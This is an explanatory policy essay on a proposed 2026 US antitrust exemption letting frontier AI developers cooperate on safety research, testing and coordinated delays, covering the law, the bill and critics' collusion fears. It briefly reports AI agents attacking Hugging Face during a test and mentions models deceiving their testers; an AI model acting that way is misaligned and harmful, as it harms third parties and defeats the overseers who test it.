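# An antitrust safe harbour for AI safety research: its effect on the incentive to cut corners, and how to keep it from covering collusion

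## What an antitrust safe harbour is, and what the 2026 dispute is about

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids rival companies from agreeing on matters over which they should compete. Under an antitrust safe harbour, conduct that meets stated conditions either does not count as a violation or exposes the companies to less liability than usual. The United States has had such safe harbours for joint research since 1984 and for sharing warnings about cyberattacks since 2015.

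In 2026 members of Congress proposed a new safe harbour for artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, compete hard for customers and investors, and a company that spends two extra months testing a model may lose some of them to a rival that does not. Some people in the industry and some policy groups argue that the fear of antitrust suits keeps these companies from working together on safety. Critics answer that the law already permits the cooperation that would be useful, and that special protection would mostly help the largest firms.

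A research-only safe harbour, the modest version of the idea, would protect joint safety research and the exchange of its results, but not agreements on prices, customers, output or release dates. It is unclear whether it would make developers less inclined to skimp on safety, and whether anyone could draw its limits tightly enough to exclude collusion. Both depend on what existing law forbids.

### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

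The main US provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would void most commercial contracts, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. In 1911 the Supreme Court settled that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints.

Section 1 applies to agreements and to nothing else. A developer that decides on its own to hold back a model for six months does not infringe it, however much its customers wanted the model sooner. (Section 2 of the Act, on monopolisation, can catch a dominant company acting alone, but it plays little part in this dispute.)

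The law defines an agreement broadly, though, and requires no signature or explicit promise. Courts look for what the Supreme Court, in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), called "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which a plaintiff may prove from emails, meetings and the order of events. Parallel behaviour alone is not enough, so two developers that each postpone a release after reading the same alarming test result have not made an agreement. But if their chief executives had talked the week before about how welcome a pause would be, a jury might infer an agreement.

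Exchanges of information are awkward for the same reason. When rivals share competitively sensitive information, such as planned prices, costs, customers or release dates, a court may treat the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement or as a restraint of trade in itself. Company lawyers therefore worry about what staff say to rivals, even when no contract is involved.

Once a plaintiff has shown that an agreement exists, the court has to choose a standard for judging it. Some agreements are per se illegal, including price-fixing, bid-rigging, the division of customers or territories, and plain agreements between competitors to limit output. The court condemns these without asking what effect they had or why the parties made them, so defendants cannot escape liability by showing that their price was fair or their motive good.

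Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, a case-by-case test. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants may then show that it also benefits competition, for instance by producing something none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit. Courts normally apply this test to joint research and to restrictions that a genuine joint project needs in order to work, such as a promise to keep a partner's data confidential.

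The rule of reason counts only benefits to competition, such as lower prices, better products and new products. A safer model may qualify as a better product, but protecting people who never bought the model is much harder to count as a benefit to competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which supports the new exemption and was written by people who advised the bill's sponsors, concedes that public-safety justifications for restraints on competition "do not fare well" even under the rule of reason, the more lenient test.

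Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can all enforce these rules. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division brings civil suits, and it also prosecutes price-fixing and similar offences as crimes, which can lead to prison. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition". State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most states also have their own antitrust statutes. Private parties can sue if the violation injured their business or property.

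A private plaintiff who wins collects treble damages, three times the proven loss, plus legal fees. Each participant in the agreement is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others contribute. Suppose an agreement among three developers cost their customers $200 million. The court would award $600 million, and the customers could collect all of it from any one of the developers. A federal official's promise not to sue leaves other possible plaintiffs free to do so, including the customers, who have the strongest financial motive.

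The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its third paragraph exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the agreement imposes no unnecessary restrictions, and real competition remains in the market. Companies claiming the exemption must prove that they meet all of these conditions. An American safe harbour would not protect developers from Article 101, so those that sell in Europe would have to comply with both American and EU law.

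### Exemptions, reduced liability, guidance and clearance

People in the debate use "safe harbour", "exemption" and "waiver" more or less as synonyms. The sponsors of the 2026 bill call it a safe harbour, its operative section is headed "Antitrust exemption", and Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a "waiver". A legal commentary on Mondaq, which republishes lawyers' analyses, warns against treating such terms as interchangeable because the protection they provide differs considerably.

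A statutory exemption gives companies the most protection. Congress exempts certain conduct from the antitrust laws, and courts must apply the exemption against every plaintiff, including private plaintiffs and, where the statute provides for it, the states. The usual model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange certain information about cyber threats, and help one another deal with them, without violating the antitrust laws. An exemption can also be conditional. The 2026 bill offers its protection as an affirmative defence, so a company relying on it would have to prove in court that it met the conditions.

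Congress can also leave the prohibition in place but reduce the legal risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does this for joint research ventures that notify the government. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a plaintiff who wins recovers the actual loss instead of three times as much. The Just Security article argues that this route is generally useless for AI safety, because the contacts that matter are fast and informal and are seldom organised as a formal venture that could notify the government.

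Agency guidance is weaker still. The Justice Department and the FTC publish a statement of how they will apply the law, as they did in April 2014 when they announced that antitrust was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Such a statement does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or the states, although Mondaq's commentary notes that judges may find it persuasive. An agency also cannot use guidance to create an exemption that Congress has not enacted. According to Just Security, enough uncertainty remained after the 2014 statement that Congress legislated 20 months later, and the statute probably did more to clarify the law than to change what it allowed.

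Finally, a company can request a business review by describing a proposed arrangement to the Justice Department, which replies with a letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC's advisory opinions work in much the same way. The answer covers only the conduct described and doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. It also often takes months to arrive, which is too slow for researchers who have found a dangerous flaw and want to warn a rival the same day.

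"Safe harbour" also refers to a proposal, unrelated to antitrust, to protect outside researchers from legal action or loss of access when they test companies' models for flaws.

### Three kinds of cooperation

How much protection developers need depends on what they want to do together. The 2026 proposals mix three activities that antitrust law treats differently.

Joint research and the exchange of findings are the least troublesome kind of cooperation. A researcher at one company might find a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a pathogen, and suspect that the same prompt works on competitors' models. Sharing it would let them fix the flaw without disclosing anything about prices or plans. Companies already do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is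 not a member, and no start-ups are.

Common testing standards carry more antitrust risk. Companies agree on which tests a model should undergo, and perhaps on which results should count as dangerous. John Connell, a Google vice-president, welcomed the 2026 bill partly because it would let the industry collaborate on standards and benchmarks, according to the press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). Devising a benchmark is research, but if companies also promise not to sell any model that fails it, they are making an agreement about products, which may shut out a small competitor that cannot afford the tests.

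Coordinated delay is an agreement to postpone or limit the training or release of models. Just Security gives an example involving distillation, the practice of training a new model on the outputs of someone else's. If several American companies have comparable new models, and each at first gives access only to trusted partners, Chinese laboratories have to wait before they can copy the capabilities. The plan fails if one company opens its model to everyone, so each company wants an assurance that the others will keep access limited. That assurance could amount to an agreement to restrict output, which the article acknowledges is potentially a per se violation.

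A research-only safe harbour covers only joint research and the exchange of findings. The bill before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), also covers coordinated delay, in a separate clause from the one on sharing information and assistance. The sponsors' press release presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and lists threat-sharing and coordinated responses to loss of control among the key provisions, but it does not mention agreements to delay a model.

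In much of the public dispute, the two sides seem to be talking about different activities, so their positions conflict less than they appear to. Officials who find the present law adequate are usually thinking of the exchange of technical findings, while executives who want an exemption may be thinking of the pace of development.

### From the withdrawn guidelines to the bill

The events behind the dispute began in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which had explained since 2000 how the agencies assessed joint ventures and similar arrangements. The guidelines did not address AI, but a Just Security article argues that they still gave companies some reassurance, and that withdrawing them increased the uncertainty.

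In 2026 the agencies held an inquiry on a replacement and invited public comments. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that asked for guidance on cooperation over AI risks. In April the Trump administration separately pledged to help companies coordinate against distillation. As of 4 August, when Just Security published its article, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security.

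Members of Congress had meanwhile started on a statute, which they first tried to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act. This annual defence policy bill passes nearly every year, so it attracts measures that might not pass on their own. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered an exemption much like the later bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June. In the Senate, the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July lists an amendment to the defence bill by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Given its sponsors and date, this was very probably the same exemption. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which left it pending without a decision.

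On 14 July 2026 the Senate failed, by 50 votes to 46, to reach the majority it needed to begin debate on the defence bill, while the House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 to 206, as MeriTalk reported in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 23 July, Schiff and Banks introduced the exemption as a separate bill, and Latta introduced a House companion with George Whitesides, a California Democrat. As of late July, PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026) listed the Senate bill before the Senate Judiciary Committee with no hearing or other activity recorded, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914* (2026) listed the companion before the House Judiciary Committee.

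### The waiver request and the reply from Washington

Until September, the subject was mainly of interest to specialists. On 12 September (the Indian Express gives the date as 11 September), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for frontier AI development to be deliberately slowed. Competitors would have to talk to one another to do this, and he wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

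The administration's side first replied publicly on 15 September, when Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said at Georgetown University that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. On the same day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. So the leading developers do not agree that they need one, although Lehane's reported remarks were about safety work in general, not a joint slowdown.

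Other objections came from outside the big laboratories. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a few commercially aligned companies should not set the rules under the protection of a waiver. Members of Congress also doubted the plan, according to a report in *The Hill* cited by PYMNTS in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

The antitrust officials quoted in Mondaq's commentary were sceptical of an exemption and fairly relaxed about cooperation. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing law was sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, also thought existing law was adequate and promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with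 a concrete concern. By 21 September, Bloomberg was reporting that the Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety.

### Where matters stood in early December 2026

By early December, no replacement for the 2000 guidelines and no guidance on AI safety was publicly known. The last firm news was the September report that the Justice Department was considering such guidance. A developer that wanted reassurance could therefore still only get an opinion from its own lawyers or request individual clearance, as at the start of the year.

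The fate of the exemption in the defence bill is harder to establish, because the accounts from September conflict. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year. But according to its headline, they had only sought one, and the public record for July shows only a proposed amendment, which the Senate had not decided on, to a bill it had not begun to debate. Gold may have been describing a private understanding among negotiators, which would reconcile the accounts, but that is a guess. It is also uncertain whether the House adopted Latta's amendment. He introduced a separate bill the day after the House vote, which suggests that he did not consider the matter settled, though sponsors often pursue two routes at once.

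Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still circulating language on chip exports for the final text, so negotiators could still have added or dropped an antitrust provision. The separate bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers after the November elections.

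## The case for protecting safety cooperation by statute

Supporters of a statute argue first that competition rewards speed. A developer that spends extra months on testing bears the full cost of the delay, while others get most of the benefit. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and warned that however responsible one company wants to be, "others can still cut corners to catch up". Each developer might prefer that all of them took more care, but none wants to be the only one to slow down.

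Supporters also think that safety findings are more useful when companies share them. Developing a good method for catching a model that deceives its testers is expensive, but sharing it costs little. One company's tests can miss problems that another's may catch, and an honest account of a near miss can spare a rival the same mistake. Small developers that cannot afford the computing power for thorough testing could borrow it.

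Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, gives the economic reason why companies do too little of this work alone. Research produces spillovers, benefits that reach rivals and the public without payment, so a company that pays for all of it recovers only part of its value. In a joint project the participants split the cost and keep more of the gain between them. (Abbott was general counsel of the FTC from 2018 to 2021.)

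Because much of the benefit of sharing goes to others, a small antitrust risk is enough to stop it. Suppose that exchanging test results would save a company $3 million in duplicated research, but its lawyer sees a 1% chance that a court would treat the exchange as part of an illegal agreement and award $600 million in damages. The expected loss is $6 million before legal fees, so the lawyer will advise against the exchange, even though it is very probably lawful and might be worth far more than $3 million to the public. Abbott calls this overdeterrence.

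Just Security adds that legal review takes time, so busy researchers may not ask for permission, and that start-ups can spare less time for it than large companies. The article quotes a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI that, without guidance or a safe harbour, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would allow little contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. The article's other evidence comes largely from the companies and their industry body.

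If uncertainty is the obstacle, Congress could make much more useful work possible by removing it. Felstead cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why. That is a guess, and reluctance to show a competitor an unfinished product would explain the choice equally well. Still, outside tests would be most useful before release, when the developer can fix the problems they reveal.

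### How the argument developed

The argument began as an analysis of existing law rather than a call for new law. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101, the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements. These included information exchange, mutual monitoring and standard-setting, along with more distant possibilities such as OpenAI's "Assist Clause", a promise in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence.

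Hua and Belfield thought legal uncertainty could deter companies from cooperating even if nobody investigated them. EU fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and private claims can be larger. In one case they cite, Mastercard faced a £14 billion claim on behalf of 46 million consumers after a European Commission decision that imposed no fine.

Hua and Belfield's remedy was careful drafting. They assumed that competition law should stand, and concluded that well-structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns under it. Supporters of a statute can cite them for the claim that uncertainty deters cooperation, but the paper's conclusion is closer to the position of an exemption's opponents.

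Felstead (2025) moved the discussion to legislation in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on American law. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, calls legislation the "cleanest and most durable" solution and offers two models for it.

One option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces liability for joint research ventures. The Act probably covers joint testing and the exchange of technical benchmarks already. But it protects only those who make or carry out a contract, so it may not cover informal contacts, and it does not cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for pauses in development, provided that each was prompted by a specific safety trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and that the process was transparent, limited in time and open to review.

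His other model is an exemption for sharing information, based on the 2015 cybersecurity law. He endorses a May 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute, the group behind the Just Security article. The clause he quotes would have exempted the exchange of "information or assistance" meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk from a frontier model. It did not mention delay. Felstead's March 2026 article makes the same case more briefly, and a later one in Lawfare focuses on coordinated pauses.

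By July 2026 the institute was supporting a bill that did cover delay. Just Security gives the effort to slow distillation as one reason for the addition and government testing as another. A recent executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days with a new model before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but any that did so alone would fall behind. They would need an agreement to wait together, and antitrust law might forbid it.

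The bill protects cooperation against six kinds of risk:

- weaponisation or theft of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including by distillation, where it seriously threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee a system or switch it off
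- AI that improves itself in ways that create one of these dangers
- weak protection against unauthorised access, where it creates one of these dangers or one of the four countries directs the access

The bill would therefore not protect research on biased or merely unreliable models. It covers fewer subjects than a research-only safe harbour but more kinds of conduct.

In its submission to the agencies, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market research group, presents cooperation within the industry as a way to limit the need for heavy regulation. It asks for a safe harbour in agency guidelines, not a statute, and wants it to cover cooperation on everyday faults such as hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. It also adopts Abbott's list of exclusions, which includes "naked" agreements on output, meaning agreements that serve no wider joint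 project. An agreement to delay models would often fit that description. Abbott would protect joint research, safety testing and technical standards, as well as the joint construction of data centres, which has little to do with safety. CEI and Abbott were both answering an official inquiry about guidelines, so asking for guidelines doesn't mean they would oppose a statute.

### What Amodei wanted a waiver for

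Anthropic had earlier asked regulators only for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that progress has become dangerously fast since AI systems began helping to build their successors. He also cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He fears that a system with the same faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage.

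Slowing down would give researchers time to study current models, which he considers far more informative about these dangers than the models of 2023. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But he wants developers to gain this time without losing their commercial position, which is possible only if their rivals slow down too. He therefore proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though he concedes that some of this is "legally challenging".

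Amodei prefers regulation because it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Because laws take time, he wants companies to start setting standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile column, quotes him as writing that it would be useful, for antitrust reasons, if the government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions".

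PYMNTS describes the waiver as protection for developing joint safety standards, while Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller's description fits the essay better, because the essay is about pace. A safe harbour that covered only research would not give Amodei what he asked for.

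It is also unclear who could grant such a waiver, since a promise from the Justice Department would not stop customers from suing. The President may be able to act without a new law. Felstead mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and may give participants a defence against antitrust claims. Otherwise, protection against private suits would have to come from Congress.

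In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) puts more weight on legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. Mandatory limits would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that pause to obey a law are not making an illegal agreement.

### Why supporters want more than guidance

Felstead and the Just Security article both support agency guidance, which could come much sooner than a statute, but they object that guidance binds too few of the people who can sue.

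Private plaintiffs worry them most, and in September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The suit alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that paying subscribers might be harmed as a result (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that his company would not wait for one.

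The allegations are unproven, and publicly supporting a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to carry one out. Even so, no statement from the Justice Department could have prevented the suit. The suit is much weaker evidence that researchers would be sued for sharing test results, since the plaintiffs are complaining about a slowdown.

Guidance does not bind state attorneys general either, and the agencies can withdraw it, as they did with the 2000 guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, was a commissioner at the time and voted against the withdrawal. A company planning several years of joint research might reasonably want protection that does not depend on election results.

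Reviving the old guidelines would not do much for the largest developers anyway. The agencies presumed a collaboration to be lawful if it fell within one of the guidelines' "safety zones". It generally qualified if the partners' combined market share was 20% or less or, for research, if at least three independent rival efforts could substitute for theirs. Felstead doubts that either test would help frontier developers.

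The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity deals with technical data such as threat signatures and internet addresses. CEI argues that it does not adequately cover jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) or deliberately corrupted training data. Better guidance could fix this gap, so the gap is a reason to update the statement more than to legislate.

Individual clearance can take months and has other drawbacks. The Justice Department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that the last possibility has kept AI companies from applying, since they could draw attention to their plans and learn nothing. A company can also hardly describe how it will respond to a flaw that nobody has found yet.

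*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, concludes that the current statutory safe harbours give only partial protection to companies that want to coordinate their pace, and that government involvement and possibly new legislation are therefore important.

### Whether lawful cooperation needs a statute

Several current and former antitrust officials have replied that honest safety work is already legal, so an exemption would add nothing. Supporters concede much of this. Felstead thinks most of the cooperation he describes, including joint testing and sharing incident reports, would probably survive a court challenge.

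Supporters of a statute argue that a company has to decide whether to cooperate before any court has ruled. Even if it would win after three years of litigation, it would still have to pay the legal costs and hand over its internal emails. A statute can change the company's decision by making the outcome more predictable, even if it permits almost nothing new. Just Security cites the 2015 cybersecurity law as the precedent.

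This is a good answer for research and warnings, but the 2026 bill may provide less certainty than its supporters hope. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of addressing a listed risk. Exclusive purpose is hard to prove when safety work also protects the company's sales and reputation, and plaintiffs could still sue and dispute its motives. The condition is meant to prevent abuse, and a looser one would reassure company lawyers more but make collusion easier to hide.

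The answer does not work for coordinated delay. An agreement between competitors to hold back their models may be per se illegal, so a statute that protected it would change what the law allows. Just Security more or less says so when it argues that Congress must act because courts give little weight to public safety as a justification for such agreements. Supporters of protecting delay then have to show that the present law forbids something the public needs, which is harder than showing that lawyers are too cautious. A member of Congress could reasonably accept the argument about cautious lawyers and still vote against protecting delay. Felstead's proposals would allow that because they put information-sharing and pauses in separate statutes, whereas the bill covers both with a single exemption.

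## The case against a new exemption

Opponents of an exemption raise two objections. The first is that the law already permits useful safety work, so a statute would be redundant. The second is that a statute would do harm, because the largest developers could use it to shut out rivals. Many critics hold both views, but the objections call for different remedies. A clear letter from the Justice Department might satisfy someone who thinks an exemption is redundant, while someone who fears a cartel would worry that the letter reassured the big companies too much.

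### The view that existing law is enough

Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Antitrust Division, argued in remarks quoted by Mondaq that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". A developer can test its own model, fix the flaws it finds and delay the release without asking anyone. Kanter also thinks the antitrust laws allow it to warn a rival about a flaw. If he is right, an exemption would do little to help honest cooperation and might protect collusion.

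On 17 September, five days after Amodei's essay appeared, the division's present head, Stanley Woodward, said in New York that no frontier laboratory had yet asked for the meeting he was offering (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*). So industry leaders were calling for relief from the law before they had asked one of its main enforcers how it applied to them. Omeed Assefi, then the division's acting head, had already said in April that he was open to "creative solutions", though he also said his staff were monitoring collaboration between AI companies (Semafor, 2026, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

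The companies did approach both Congress and federal regulators soon afterwards, by 7 October, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). But they wanted a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, which is much more than clearance for a joint testing programme. Woodward's point about ordinary safety work therefore still stands.

Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, called existing law sufficient in a remark quoted by Mondaq. She was referring to the laws on "dangerous, unvetted or defective products", which contain no exception for AI. A company that releases an untested model may already face legal trouble whatever its rivals do, which would give it a reason to be careful even without an agreement with them.

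The widest collection of expert opinion is *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber asked a panel of antitrust specialists how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance, and one was willing to accept either. The Chamber says it chose the panel from across the political spectrum, but the group is small and the answers are short. The answers are also less informative about a research-only safe harbour, because the Chamber asked only about coordinated delay, where the legal risk is greatest.

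One contributor saw little point in cluttering the law with special exceptions when a standard-setting organisation could serve the same purpose. Such organisations bring together an industry's technical experts to agree on specifications, under procedures meant to keep commercial matters out of the discussion. Another contributor wanted the agencies to answer requests for individual clearance promptly, because an answer can set limits as well as reassure the applicants. The same contributor warned that industries have a long history of writing anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

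A third reason was that AI changes faster than statutes do. An agency can amend or withdraw guidance that is no longer useful, while a badly drafted exemption may stay in force for decades. Supporters of a statute consider it a defect that guidance can be changed so easily.

Miller, a lawyer who advises companies, also thinks that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. OpenAI's statement that it needs no waiver for its current safety talks is consistent with this view.

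Another reason to leave the law alone is that it protects competition in safety. Clubic, a French technology site, reports a warning from Roger Alford, a law professor and former second-ranking official in the Antitrust Division. He said that developers who jointly agreed not to deploy safety measures could be accused of manipulating quality, meaning that they had agreed not to improve their products. The European Commission has fined carmakers for something similar. A loosely drafted exemption could give developers a defence for an agreement to do less on safety.

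### What guidance would leave unsettled

The main weakness of this position is that guidance cannot stop private suits. Mondaq's commentary, which favours guidance, concedes that aggressive private plaintiffs may still try to punish companies for legitimate safety measures. State attorneys general are also free to disagree with federal enforcers. Earlier in 2026 the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, but a group of states continued the case. In April a federal jury found that the company had broken the law, according to Semafor. The case did not involve safety or guidance, but it shows that federal leniency doesn't end a company's legal exposure.

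Even so, guidance would remove a large part of the risk. An investigation of a company's conduct, unlike a merger review, has no strict timetable. Clubic describes how one can last for years and require millions of pages of documents, while executives give evidence and investigators hold the devices of several hundred employees. A company can go through this even if the government finds nothing wrong, so it would gain a good deal from a clear statement that the federal agencies will not open such an investigation over shared test results.

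The remaining risk of private lawsuits depends on what the companies do together. To recover damages, a plaintiff has to show a loss that came from reduced competition. If two developers exchange a prompt that defeats their safeguards and both repair the flaw, it is hard to see what their customers have lost. If the same developers agree to hold back a better model for six months, subscribers can at least argue that they paid for a worse one. Guidance might therefore give companies nearly enough protection for research and warnings, but far too little for coordinated delay. Even for research and warnings, the remaining risk could still deter them when the saving from working together is modest, because a small chance of a treble-damages award can outweigh it.

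One Chamber contributor cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which helps to explain why courts give public safety so little weight as a justification. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, and the Supreme Court refused to accept that as a justification. By the same reasoning, developers could not defend a slowdown on the ground that competition makes AI dangerous.

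David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, thinks this problem can be avoided. In a post that Clubic reports, he argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, presumably because a catastrophe would damage the market itself. He added that they are protected as ancillary restraints, which are restrictions that a genuine joint project needs. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the laboratories weakened this defence by emphasising the slowdown itself, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated later releases as a side effect.

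Experienced antitrust lawyers disagree about how existing law would treat an agreement to slow AI development, so it is difficult to claim that the law is clear throughout. A safe harbour limited to research would avoid this dispute, because joint research usually has benefits that courts already take into account.

The case for guidance also depends on agencies that have been slow to provide it. The comment period on new collaboration guidelines closed in May, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and more than six months later the guidelines had still not appeared. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has complained that the withdrawal of the old guidelines "left millions of businesses in the dark", so he presumably thinks companies need some guidance.

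One contributor who favoured individual clearance wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Two departures from the Justice Department give some grounds for doubt. Semafor reported that Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division before Assefi, lost her post after lobbyists bypassed her staff to press for an end to the Live Nation case. According to Clubic, Alford left the department involuntarily after publicly criticising its approval of a merger. If lobbying can influence a merger or a lawsuit, it can presumably influence a clearance letter too. Congress can also be lobbied, but it has to publish the text of an exemption and vote on it.

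### Whether customers punish unsafe products

If Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is right, developers would take care without an exemption or a slowdown. According to Clubic, he argues that they have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product and a careless company will fall behind. He compared the industry to carmaking, arguing that refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe is quite different from giving up on building better ones.

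If Zuckerberg is right, competition already rewards caution, and the supporters' premise that it rewards speed is at least half wrong. He is probably right about some faults. A coding assistant that keeps deleting files will quickly lose its users, and a large business can test a model before it signs a contract. Competition may do more to fix such faults than a committee of rivals would.

But customers can punish only the harms they can see, and they have little reason to punish harms that fall on someone else. If a developer protects its systems so badly that a foreign government steals its best model, the service still works as before, so subscribers notice nothing. A model that helps a stranger design a pathogen may also serve its millions of ordinary users very well.

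The attack on Hugging Face in July fits this pattern. It harmed another company rather than OpenAI's subscribers, and it came from a test, so nobody could have prevented it by declining to buy a product. Holland & Knight record that OpenAI later paused some of its training and slowed other development. But this happened after the damage, and only because the attack came to light.

Not all opponents of an exemption share Zuckerberg's confidence, and it is possible to reject an exemption without believing that the market will take care of safety. One of the Chamber's contributors rejected special treatment but argued in the same answer that the major developers have already shown that they lack the incentive to protect the public, and wanted regulation in advance.

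### The fear of a protected cartel

Ferguson objects that established companies might use legal protection to keep out newcomers. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience at Georgetown, according to Mondaq. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that such companies want to "insulate their incumbency from challenge".

He worries about combining regulation with an antitrust exemption. Regulation makes it more expensive to enter a market, and an exemption lets the companies already in it discuss matters on which they would normally compete. Together, the two policies would make it hard for newcomers to enter and leave established companies with less need to outdo one another.

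The power to define "safe" would make this easier. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that a company which helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a rival's model can pass it. This could happen even if the company is sincere. Suppose a group of developers decides that a model is safe only if its maker can monitor how people use it and cut off anyone who misuses it. That rule is reasonable for a model that runs on its maker's servers, but no open model could satisfy it, because users download open models and run them on their own machines. The group could therefore exclude developers of open models without discussing competition.

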